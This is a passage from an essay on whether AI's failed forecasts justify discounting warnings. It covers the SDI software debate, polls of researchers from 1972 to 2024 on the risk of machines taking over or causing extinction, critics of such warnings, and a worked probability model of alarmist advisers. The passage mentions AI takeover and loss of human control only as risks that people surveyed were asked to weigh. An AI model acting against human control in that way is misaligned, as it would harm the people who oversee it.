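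McCarthy's main example was the software that ran AT&T's electronic telephone exchanges. *Computing for SDI* (1985), the earlier draft, says the software worked when the company switched it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He proposed that SDI's programmers use simulated battles and mathematical proofs that parts of the program were correct. He added that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack.

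He was right that Parnas had not proved a theorem, but the telephone network was a poor comparison. In the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter, Barry Shein of Boston University passed on stories from a friend who had worked on Bell's software. The friend said that thousands of calls could drop at once, but callers just dialled again while a backup took over. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) compared missile defence with five other uses of computers, including telephone exchanges, the space shuttle and fighter jets. It found that only missile defence had all the difficulties it listed, including an intelligent enemy trying to fool the system.

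The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave a more careful answer in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Its members judged that the necessary hardware and software technology could be developed within several years, but admitted that the software would contain errors and that nobody could test the full system short of war. They did not expect AI or expert systems to be enough on their own. They expected any defence deployed in the 1990s to be far from perfect, and valued it mainly for making Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed.

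They proposed making the parts of the defence less dependent on each other. Nobody can test the whole American missile force either, they pointed out, but if one missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can estimate how the rest will perform, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. Tight coordination between the defensive weapons would in some cases improve performance by only about 20 per cent, and they thought it worth giving up most of that gain to get a system they could test in pieces.

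Richard Lipton, a panel member from Princeton, defended this idea against Parnas at Stanford in December 1985. According to a CPSR member's account in the digest, Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the original design, but reminded the audience that scientists had often been wrong to call things impossible. Lipton proposed separate armed platforms in space, each with its own sensors and computers. Parnas replied that the platforms would still form a system, because the problem was too hard to solve without sharing information between them.

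Parnas also questioned whether the layers of the defence would fail independently. Suppose the Soviet Union fires 9,000 warheads, and each of three layers would stop 90 per cent of them on its own. If the layers fail independently, 9 warheads get through. If the same mistake makes all three layers miss the same warheads, 900 get through. The 90 per cent figure is invented, but 9,000 was roughly the size of the Soviet arsenal. Nobody had shown which case was closer to the truth.

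Bowyer, who taught the dispute to engineering students, considers Parnas's technical argument essentially correct. In his view, the defenders explained how someone might build the system but not how anyone would know that it worked. That is a fair description of the MIT debate he used. The panel's written report did address testing, but it never showed that the parts could be made independent enough. SDI was never built, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so events did not settle the dispute.

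### How failure affects a warning

AI's failed promises weakened warnings about jobs to the extent that those warnings relied on machines that had not appeared. The same failures gave critics of automated warfare evidence to cite. In 1985, a sceptic who remembered AI's record had reason both to discount Feigenbaum's claims about thinking machines and to listen to Parnas.

But a bust can also make warnings about unreliability seem less urgent, because people worry about trusting a machine only when someone proposes to trust it. Until the 1980s, according to *Computing, research, and war*, the American military had not tied its AI research to specific objectives and products. The critics of 1985 were writing during a boom, when officials had money to spend and believed the promises they had heard. Once DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle, nobody needed to argue that it would be unsafe in battle.

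The two kinds of warning are hardest to separate when a machine is powerful in one respect and unreliable in another. Wiener's war machine plays its game very well but destroys the country that built it. An engineer might call that a specification error, while a general might say the machine did not work. If a computer can fire lasers within seconds but cannot tell a moonrise from an attack, both its power and its unreliability make it dangerous. Evidence that such machines still lack common sense would not be reassuring if they were also becoming faster and better armed.

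Parnas made both kinds of warning about the same system. At Stanford he argued that Americans could never trust the software and so would keep their offensive missiles. He also argued that Soviet leaders could not count on it to fail and would have to plan as though it worked, and he expected their decisions to harm the United States. If the software had failed publicly, that would have confirmed American doubts and might also have reassured Soviet leaders.

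## What researchers have thought of the risk since 1972: surveys and recollections

We cannot tell from the writings of Wiener, Weizenbaum and Parnas how many AI researchers shared their worries. A poll is better suited to that question, and Michie published one in 1973. Nobody is known to have polled the field about danger again for more than thirty years, a gap that includes the whole boom and bust of the 1980s.

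### The poll of 1972

Michie reported the results in the *Nature* article in which he described the Lake Como meeting. The 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so some probably expected both large benefits and a substantial risk.

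Michie gave these results in two sentences and a graph. He did not say how he had found the 67, how many others had declined, or how many of the 67 had skipped the question about takeover. *Michie Survey*, a web page by AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that collects forecasts about AI, leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell, who worked from Michie's papers, attributes it to him. If Michie did run it, he may have asked people he knew, shortly after spending five days discussing the dangers with some of them. He presented the figures only as "samples of subjective opinion" on a subject that had no objective basis for prediction.

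The respondents were far more cautious about timing than Simon and Newell had been. Fewer than a third expected a computer with adult human intelligence within twenty years, nearly a third chose fifty years, and the rest thought it would take longer. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that the median answer, fifty years, was further off than the median answers in most polls of the early 2010s. This counts against the common belief that early AI researchers were all wildly optimistic. Some of the best-known ones were, but their views were not typical of the field by 1972.

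The poll came before Lighthill's survey appeared and long before expert systems failed, but six years after a committee ended most American work on machine translation. Concern about capable machines had therefore survived one bust, although few of the respondents had probably worked on translation.

A second study from the same period dealt with nearer dangers. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports what 41 AI experts told four engineers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute about imaginary products such as a robot tutor. The engineers used the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group answered, and may then change their answers. The three rounds took about five hours of each expert's time, and the engineers admitted that some had answered half-heartedly.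 They described the results for a wider audience in *IEEE Spectrum* (1974).

The experts were more hopeful about products than Michie's respondents were about general intelligence. They expected a typewriter that could take dictation at normal speed, as accurately as a human typist, to exist as a prototype by the mid-1980s. The four engineers discussed dangers including lost jobs, government monitoring of individuals, decisions being made by fewer people, and complete dependence on machines for economic forecasting. They also pointed out that some laboratory robots were already fast and strong enough to injure people. They did not mention asking anyone about machines escaping human control.

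Nobody at Lake Como had proposed limits on research, but Firschein and his co-authors suggested a review board, like those in medicine, that could recommend legislation and set safety standards for robots. Two of them worked at SRI, which depended on ARPA for its robot research, and all four wanted these products to succeed. They evidently saw no harm in discussing hazards and regulation in the main magazine of their profession a year after Lighthill's survey, so if such talk carried a stigma, it had not yet affected them.

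### Thirty years without a poll

The next poll that AI Impacts lists, even on the simpler question of timing, dates from 2005. Its separate list of polls about risk, *Surveys of experts on levels of AI Risk* (2023), begins in 2016, although a few earlier polls on timing also asked whether the result would be good or bad. In the 2005 poll, 26 technology experts, few of whom worked in AI, rated a machine equivalent to the human brain at 5.6 out of 10 for its benefit to humanity.

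Unless an unlisted poll turns up, nobody can directly test the claim that busts suppressed concern, because that would require asking similar people the same question before 1987 and again in the 1990s. The only other evidence is scattered writing from the time and people's memories.

People continued to discuss AI's effects on society. The journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop told the 1984 panel, in the transcript printed by AI Magazine (1985), that members of the public he had met didn't distinguish AI from other computing and were "just worried about the impact of very capable, smart computers". A technical report from the University of British Columbia, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988), discussed work, privacy and decision-making as the market for expert systems was collapsing. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in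 the 1980s partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence, according to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. These examples concern jobs, privacy and weapons, so we can't infer from them how many researchers still thought about a takeover.

General intelligence became a less common goal. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991, complaining of a "retreat into specialized subproblems". Brooks was promoting a rival approach, in which robots would become intelligent by interacting directly with the world, so he had a reason to make other researchers sound timid. But he was describing his colleagues at the time, not recalling them years later. In 1994 David Brée, who led the AI group at Manchester University, told Haigh, then a student, that AI was mostly "thrashing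 around" with perhaps three "islands of success", an opinion that would give a researcher little reason to fear what the field produced.

Haigh gives two reasons why neural network researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". The winter had "stigmatized" it, and researchers who worked with logic and rules dominated the AI societies and made the others feel unwelcome. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested. By then they had a larger conference of their own, so they may simply have had no use for his.

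A stigma against the term "artificial intelligence" is also different from a stigma against worrying about its dangers. Someone who wrote "machine learning" on a grant application to avoid reminding reviewers of expert systems may never have thought about machines escaping control, and so had no concern to hide. The new names could still have reduced discussion of danger, because people who do not think of themselves as building artificial intelligence have less reason to ask what would happen if somebody succeeded.

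Later recollections of the period need particular care. Researchers who kept working towards general intelligence and eventually prospered look braver if everyone around them was dismissive. Those who gave up are seldom interviewed. Anyone asked today about the mood of 1995 also knows how the field later developed, which makes it easy to mistake ordinary doubt for prejudice.

### The panel of 2008–09

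The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the American society that had held the 1984 panel under an earlier name, made the profession's first organised attempt to examine the question. Its president commissioned a study of "long-term AI futures" under Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. The study had 25 members, including Barbara Grosz, who had written about the field's fear of a winter in the 1990s. Nineteen people met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

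AAAI asked the panel to consider what might follow if AI succeeded, and to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". It also asked the panel to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. The society gave as its reason anxiety among scientists and the public, which it connected with Jack Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", the novelist Vernor Vinge's writings and popular films. Michie had given Good's article to his group at Lake Como 37 years earlier. The society did not mention the field's failed forecasts as a reason for either doubt or caution.

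In their report that August, the two chairs wrote that the members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. The members did agree that researchers should learn more about how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The panel largely rejected the warning about capability and accepted a milder form of the warning about unreliability. People who had seen a bust might well reach that conclusion, but so might anyone who looked at the programs of 2009.

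The panel met three years before a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest began the current boom, and before attendance at AI conferences had fully recovered from the AI winter. Senior researchers thought the subject worth a formal study while their field was still out of fashion, which is evidence against the idea that concern simply followed capability.

Selman sounded more worried a few years later. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, which collects remarks from people who had answered another poll, he called recent successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning", naming IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, self-driving cars and progress in machine learning. He was concerned about fitting such systems into society, not about a takeover, but he gave improved performance as his reason.

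### Surveys since 2016

Regular surveys of AI researchers began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the 2022 and 2023 rounds with the first. In each round, the surveyors asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table lists the results alongside those of older polls, though the surveys used different definitions of human-level AI and asked different kinds of people.

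| Year | People who answered | Middle forecast of human-level AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | 26 technology experts | 2085 | 80 |
| 2006 | Participants at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| 2013 | 29 leading AI researchers | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | 2060 | 38 |
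| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 2047 | 24 |

Forecasts seem to lengthen after the busts and shorten as AI improves. The evidence for the lengthening comes from two small polls, one of which included few AI researchers. The shortening is better established. The expected date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

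Grace and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

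Wording affects such answers a great deal. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The median forecast was 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation, though the two achievements are nearly the same. Because wording changes the answers this much, the percentages for extinction can only be rough.

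Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who had served on the 2008–09 panel, refused to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Researchers who think such machines unlikely will give answers on that assumption that overstate the danger they see. About 20,000 people received invitations and roughly one in seven replied. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but that check can miss people who, like Dietterich, read the questions and stopped.

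*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, let researchers name their own worries. In June and July 2024, the team wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. It analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3 per cent of the people invited. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent is higher because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

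O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named an existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, the difficulty of making AI act on human values and instructions. About 5 per cent named hype, more than named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that existential risk gets far more attention in the media and in policy than researchers give it.

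The two surveys can be reconciled because one measured how likely respondents thought extinction was and the other what worried them most. A person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name disinformation as the greatest worry, because disinformation is already happening. Both teams also had their own views on the subject. Grace works for an organisation concerned with existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues had argued that attention to such risks crowds out more immediate and unequal harms.

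Other recent surveys fall between the two. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, about a third of the language-technology researchers in a survey described by IFLScience thought that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of all-out nuclear war. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Michie's respondents seem to have held a similar mix of views.

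In 2025 a new AAAI panel on the future of AI research published 475 people's answers to questions on topics that researchers felt were being poorly presented to the public. Seventy-six per cent thought it unlikely that enlarging current systems would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 77 per cent would put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Doubts about one method did not make AGI a disreputable goal. In the 2024 survey, according to Tech Brew (2025), 51 per cent said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, so Brooks's remark that nobody talked about it no longer held.

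All these answers are dated. The newest large sample is from the summer of 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

### Researchers who lived through a bust

O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether worries varied with gender, employer, optimism, opinion of the public and belief that AGI was inevitable. They did not test age or length of career, so their results cannot show whether veterans of the late 1980s rate the danger lower than newcomers do. Such a comparison would include few veterans, because someone who began a doctorate at 23 in 1984 was 62 by 2023, and the field grew enormously over that time. Dietterich's refusal also suggests that veterans who dislike the question will not answer it.

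Grace and colleagues found one difference between groups in all three rounds: researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. AI in South Korea kept growing through the American AI winter, which may have left teachers in North America with a caution that they passed on to their students. This is only a guess. Japan had a famous disappointment of its own, and national attitudes to technology differ for many other reasons.

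### Stigma or slow progress

About half of the people who answered Michie's question in 1972 thought the risk of a takeover was more than negligible. Half a century later, between 38 and 51 per cent of a much larger group gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The questions are too different to compare properly, but nothing in the answers suggests that researchers take the danger less seriously now than they did before the busts of the 1970s and 1980s. If concern did fall, it must have fallen and recovered during the years without polls.

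If there was such a fall, researchers may have gone on worrying but kept quiet, because the failures had made talk of powerful machines embarrassing. Or they may have worried less, because the machines were not improving. With invented numbers, a researcher in 1972 might have seen a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a lifetime and a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it came, or a 10 per cent risk overall. If slow progress cut the first figure to 10 per cent by 1990, the overall risk would fall to 2 per cent, and the researcher would reasonably turn to other subjects. If the overall estimate stayed at 10 per cent but only one worried researcher in five dared to say so, the journals would contain just as little about it. In both cases, people would start discussing the risk again when AI began to work.

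The passing of time alone cannot have justified much of a fall in concern. A person whose beliefs matched Michie's poll would have put a third of the probability on human-level AI arriving before 1992, a third on its arriving between 1992 and 2022, and a third on later. In 1972 this person would have seen about a 44 per cent chance of human-level AI in the next thirty years. In 1992, with no such machine in sight, the first third would drop out and the chance for the next thirty years would become 50 per cent. To become less worried, the person would have had to learn that the problem was harder than it had seemed. Many researchers had learned this from the combinatorial explosion and from expert systems that lacked common sense.

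Respondents' forecasts moved thirteen years earlier after ChatGPT appeared, which is some evidence against a lasting prejudice. But ChatGPT also made the subject respectable, and in 2023 prominent researchers signed two public letters about the dangers. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. The whole difference may be that distant forecasts are easier to shift than near ones, but some respondents may also have felt freer to say what they already thought.

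Private papers from the late 1980s and 1990s could distinguish between the two explanations if they showed researchers admitting to fears they left out of their publications. John McCarthy is one of the few people whose opinion is on record from both before and after. In 1990 he gave the same range for human-level AI, five to five hundred years, as in his private letter of 1972. He had not become more embarrassed by the subject, but the range was so wide that he could have kept it despite almost any amount of slow progress.

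## Whether failed promises are a reason to discount warnings

Dostert, Simon and Newell, unlike McCarthy, named dates that passed, and some critics now cite failures like theirs against people who warn about AI. The full argument runs as follows, though few critics state every step:

1. People who needed money for AI research repeatedly overstated what AI could do.
2. Today's warnings depend on forecasts about AI by people who also need money.
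3. Forecasts from people with that record and that motive deserve a discount.
4. The warnings therefore deserve a discount too.

At most, this argument justifies believing the warnings less. People often use it to justify ignoring them, but that would require much more evidence.

### The critics

Thomas Haigh comes closest to making the whole argument, in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. He compares a failed forecast of Simon's with two that company heads made in 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected superhuman general intelligence within four or five years, and Elon Musk expected it within one or two. In 2023, hundreds of machine learning experts signed a one-sentence statement that called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I." Haigh calls the statement "critihype", a term he takes from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology,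 for criticism that feeds on promoters' inflated claims. In Haigh's view, an industry that warns of its product's terrible power reinforces the belief that AI matters more than anything else.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They think that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction share an unproven belief that AI will become very powerful, and that both distract the public from the harm AI companies already do. Their argument is about present systems and profits, so it would hold even if every forecaster of the 1950s had been honest.

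Other critics object to the forecasts themselves. Rodney Brooks argued in a 2017 essay that people see a machine do one thing well and wrongly assume it has the wider competence a person would need to do it. He publishes dated predictions of his own and scores them every year, which makes his scepticism unusually easy to check. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in 2016 that most experts thought superintelligence too distant to worry about. According to *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used a talk to ask listeners to doubt the assumptions behind the warnings, and to be doubly sceptical of the extreme claims and policies that seem to follow from them. The reply, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, treats whether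 the core idea is right separately from how people argue about it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, questions the motives of those giving the warnings. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would require AI companies to assess risks and accept outside testing. According to Axios, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company wants rules that protect it from competitors. The seriousness of that charge doesn't depend on whether past forecasts came true.

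### The record of forecasts

Some people did exaggerate to get money, as Robert Cooper of DARPA later admitted. But forecasts also failed when no grant was obviously at stake. I. J. Good, the mathematician whose article on an "ultraintelligent" machine Michie gave to his group at Lake Como, is the most relevant example because he was issuing a warning. Muehlhauser traced Good's forecasts, which were all wrong and kept moving later. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take between about 13 and 30 years, if anyone built one within the century. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and in 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years.

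Critics sometimes exaggerate this record. Haigh writes that in 1960 Simon predicted superhuman general intelligence within a decade, but the sentence people usually quote from that year allows twenty years and says machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that, in the rest of the passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. Simon was still far too early, but he was probably not describing a machine that surpassed people at everything.

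The best-known collection of old forecasts is too narrow for reliable statistics. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an early version in 2012 and found that more than a third of the forecasters had predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they wrote, and that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Muehlhauser later sorted a version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's contractors had assembled the collection, and most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Most early AI papers gave no date, so the collection also leaves out researchers who were too cautious to guess.

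It is more informative to ask when particular forecasts came true.

| Forecast | Expected by | When it came true | Time taken, compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful machine translation (Dostert, 1954) | 1957–59 | Canadian weather bulletins in the late 1970s, ordinary text online in the 2000s | About five to ten times |
| World chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1997 | Four times |
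| Important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on any reading | Four to seven times |
| Continuous speech, 10,000 words (Roberts's target, 1971) | 1976 | By 1993 in DARPA's programme, 1997 in shops | Four to five times |
| Machine far beyond any human intellect (Good, 1962) | 1978 | Not by December 2026 | At least four times |

Simon and Newell had said that a computer would "discover and prove" the theorem. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but few mathematicians would call it one of the great questions. That objection doesn't apply to the results of 2026. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, The New York Times reported. Many results in computer science had relied on the hypothesis,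 so the refutation was an unexpected discovery as well as a proof. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

The forecasters in the table were therefore badly wrong about dates but mostly right about what machines would eventually do. If Altman's forecast of four or five years is too short by a factor of four, as the table suggests, superhuman general intelligence would arrive between 2040 and 2044. Five famous forecasts are too few to establish the factor, and people remember some of them because they failed so badly. But even with this harsh correction, it would arrive within the lifetimes of most people now alive.

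More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. Haigh writes that in the 2010s machine learning tools "exceeded expectations in one application after another". Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their own forecasts forward by thirteen years. Correcting a present-day forecast for the overoptimism of the 1960s could therefore make it less accurate.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the day in a 1965 RAND report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser judges the criticism largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and says AI researchers hardly answered it. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Haigh argued that language models are unlikely to produce new ideas because they build text one word at a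 time. He gave ChatGPT six altered versions of a well-known probability puzzle, and it gave bad advice on all six. That was good evidence about ChatGPT at the time, but Anthropic says that in October 2026 one of its language models found the central algorithm for a separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input.

### Who gains from a warning

The argument's premise about money fits the forecasts of Altman and Musk well, because they have to persuade investors. It is a worse fit for many of the people who give warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, though at 75 he was also near retirement. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Parnas had given up $1,000 a day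 when he resigned from the missile defence panel. People who give up money to warn others can still be mistaken, but it is hard to argue that they did it for the money.

Warnings can also bring in money. Feigenbaum's alarm about Japan helped win funds for research like his own. Garvey saw the same pattern in 2018 with China in Japan's place, but thought this threat "may have some substance", because the Chinese government had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. A claim can be true even when it serves the speaker's interests. Organisations that study AI risk also need donors, and donors who fear extinction are more likely to support a group that takes the fear seriously. Muehlhauser did his review for one such funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, which was deciding how much attention the risk deserved.

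It is hard to tell whether Amodei's proposal serves Anthropic's interests. A government with the power to block risky training could block Anthropic's, which might seriously hurt its business. Small competitors might find the testing even harder to afford, which would support Sacks's charge, though less so if the rules applied only to companies of Anthropic's size. The charge would be stronger if the rules spared Anthropic while burdening its rivals.

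People can also benefit from spreading doubt about a danger. From the 1950s tobacco companies encouraged the public to think that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. AI companies that want to avoid regulation have a similar motive for calling the dangers fanciful. Academics have a milder motive, because after a bust they can protect their field's reputation and grants by dismissing talk of superintelligence. Some of the scepticism that followed the AI winter may therefore be a product of funder pressure. By 2018 there was little sign of an organised campaign, and sceptics argued mostly in journals and the press. Etzioni even apologised for having quoted a comparison between Donald Trump and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about superintelligence.

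If financial interest justifies discounting a warning about AI, it also justifies discounting a reassurance. An executive who tells investors that superhuman machines are coming and tells legislators that no new rules are needed gains from both statements.

### Warnings that depend on a date

A failed forecast weakens a warning only if the warning relies on a similar forecast. Some warnings rely heavily on dates. A person who wants governments to halt AI development this year, at great expense, needs reasons to think dangerous machines may be close. If they are 40 years away, a halt now would sacrifice many benefits, and researchers might learn little from it about the machines that eventually matter.

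Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose does not depend on a predicted date, and neither does a warning that machines are unreliable. Machines could also come to dominate the world without doing so soon. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that such a future need not arrive soon or suddenly, and he considers a sudden change quite unlikely.

Many practical proposals fall between these extremes. Suppose that researchers need 15 years to learn how to control a very capable machine, and a forecaster predicts that it will arrive in five. If the forecast is right, they are already ten years late. If it was too optimistic by a factor of four, the machine will arrive in 20 years, and they have five years before they must begin. The correction makes the situation seem much less desperate, but the work is still worth starting soon.

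### How large a discount

How much to discount a warning depends on how often its source gives warnings when nothing is wrong. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next few decades. An adviser then warns of one. The listener thinks this adviser would give a warning 90 per cent of the time if a catastrophe were coming. In 1,000 such situations there would be 100 catastrophes, and the adviser would warn before 90 of them. The adviser would also give some false warnings in the other 900.

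| How often the adviser warns when no catastrophe is coming | False warnings | True warnings | Chance of catastrophe after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 60% | 540 | 90 | 14% |
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 10% |

The listener should believe a careful adviser far more than an alarmist. But even a warning from the worst adviser in the table cannot lower the estimate below the original 10 per cent. Someone who gives the same warning whatever the facts provides no information, so the listener must rely on other evidence. A warning could lower the estimate only if the adviser were more likely to give it when things were safe than when they were dangerous.

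The same method shows how much a bad record should matter. Suppose the listener thinks the adviser is equally likely to be careful, with false warnings 10 per cent of the time, or alarmist, with false warnings 60 per cent of the time. One warning then raises the listener's estimate from 10 to 22 per cent. Now suppose the listener learns that the adviser also warned of a catastrophe on three earlier occasions when none was coming. A careful adviser would give three such false warnings in 1 case out of 1,000 and an alarmist in 216, so this adviser is almost certainly an alarmist. The estimate falls to 14 per cent, and further false alarms would hardly reduce it. Garvey writes that after the first bust the promises of AI scientists were "no longer worth anything", but a warning that was literally worth nothing would leave the estimate at 10 per cent.

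Slow progress can also lower the original 10 per cent, but that is a judgement about the technology, and new results can reverse it. The estimate should fall to zero only if the listener has a separate reason to think the catastrophe impossible.

Whether a fall from 22 to 14 per cent should change anyone's behaviour depends on how much the precaution costs relative to the loss. A precaution that would fully prevent the loss is worth taking whenever the chance of loss is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. If the precaution costs a fifth as much as the loss, the threshold is 20 per cent, and the adviser's bad record would change the decision. If it costs a hundredth as much, the threshold is 1 per cent and the record makes no difference.

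### How people respond to false alarms

Psychologists have tested whether people discount warnings after false alarms, and by how much. Shlomo Breznitz of the University of Haifa did the founding experiments and described them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). According to Nautilus, he threatened volunteers with painful shocks, then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. One chapter of the book covers attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms.

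*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured decisions as well as trust. Students at the University of Washington played managers who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. A computer aid advised them, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. Over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, the most cautious version recommended salt 56 times, with 38 false alarms and no missed frosts. The least cautious recommended it 15 times, with eight false alarms and 11 missed frosts.

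More false alarms reduced trust, but only moderately. On a scale from one to six, average trust was 2.3 with the most cautious aid and 2.8 with the least cautious. The students followed the advice less at both extremes, probably because they also lost respect for an aid that missed frosts. A small reduction in false alarms, from 64 to 60 per cent of recommendations, made no significant difference. Telling the students the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in decisions about weather. Every version of their aid was wrong more than half the time it recommended salt, so the experiment does not show how people treat a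 source that is usually right.

A later online experiment, which Nautilus also describes, compared the effects of false alarms and missed disasters over ten simulated seasons. People who received many false alarms spent less on protection than people who received accurate forecasts. People whose forecasters often missed disasters spent more, even when told they were safe, because they had stopped believing it. A sceptic who wrongly calls a danger imaginary can therefore lose credibility too.

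American tornado warnings provide a test outside the laboratory, because about three quarters of them are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than otherwise similar tornadoes elsewhere. But casualty figures do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

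Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a severe storm. They estimated that when a county's false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of residents taking any protective action were about 18 per cent lower. Yet residents did not seem to know how many false alarms they had lived through. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms one or two out of ten, although the official rate in most areas was over 50 per cent. These ratings also did not predict what people did. A conscious judgement about the forecasters' record therefore probably does not explain why people responded less in counties with more false alarms.

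In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find the same result in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter or other precautions, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. About 30 per cent of the participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, yet they were not noticeably complacent. Participants reported their own behaviour, however, and some may have described what they thought they should have done.

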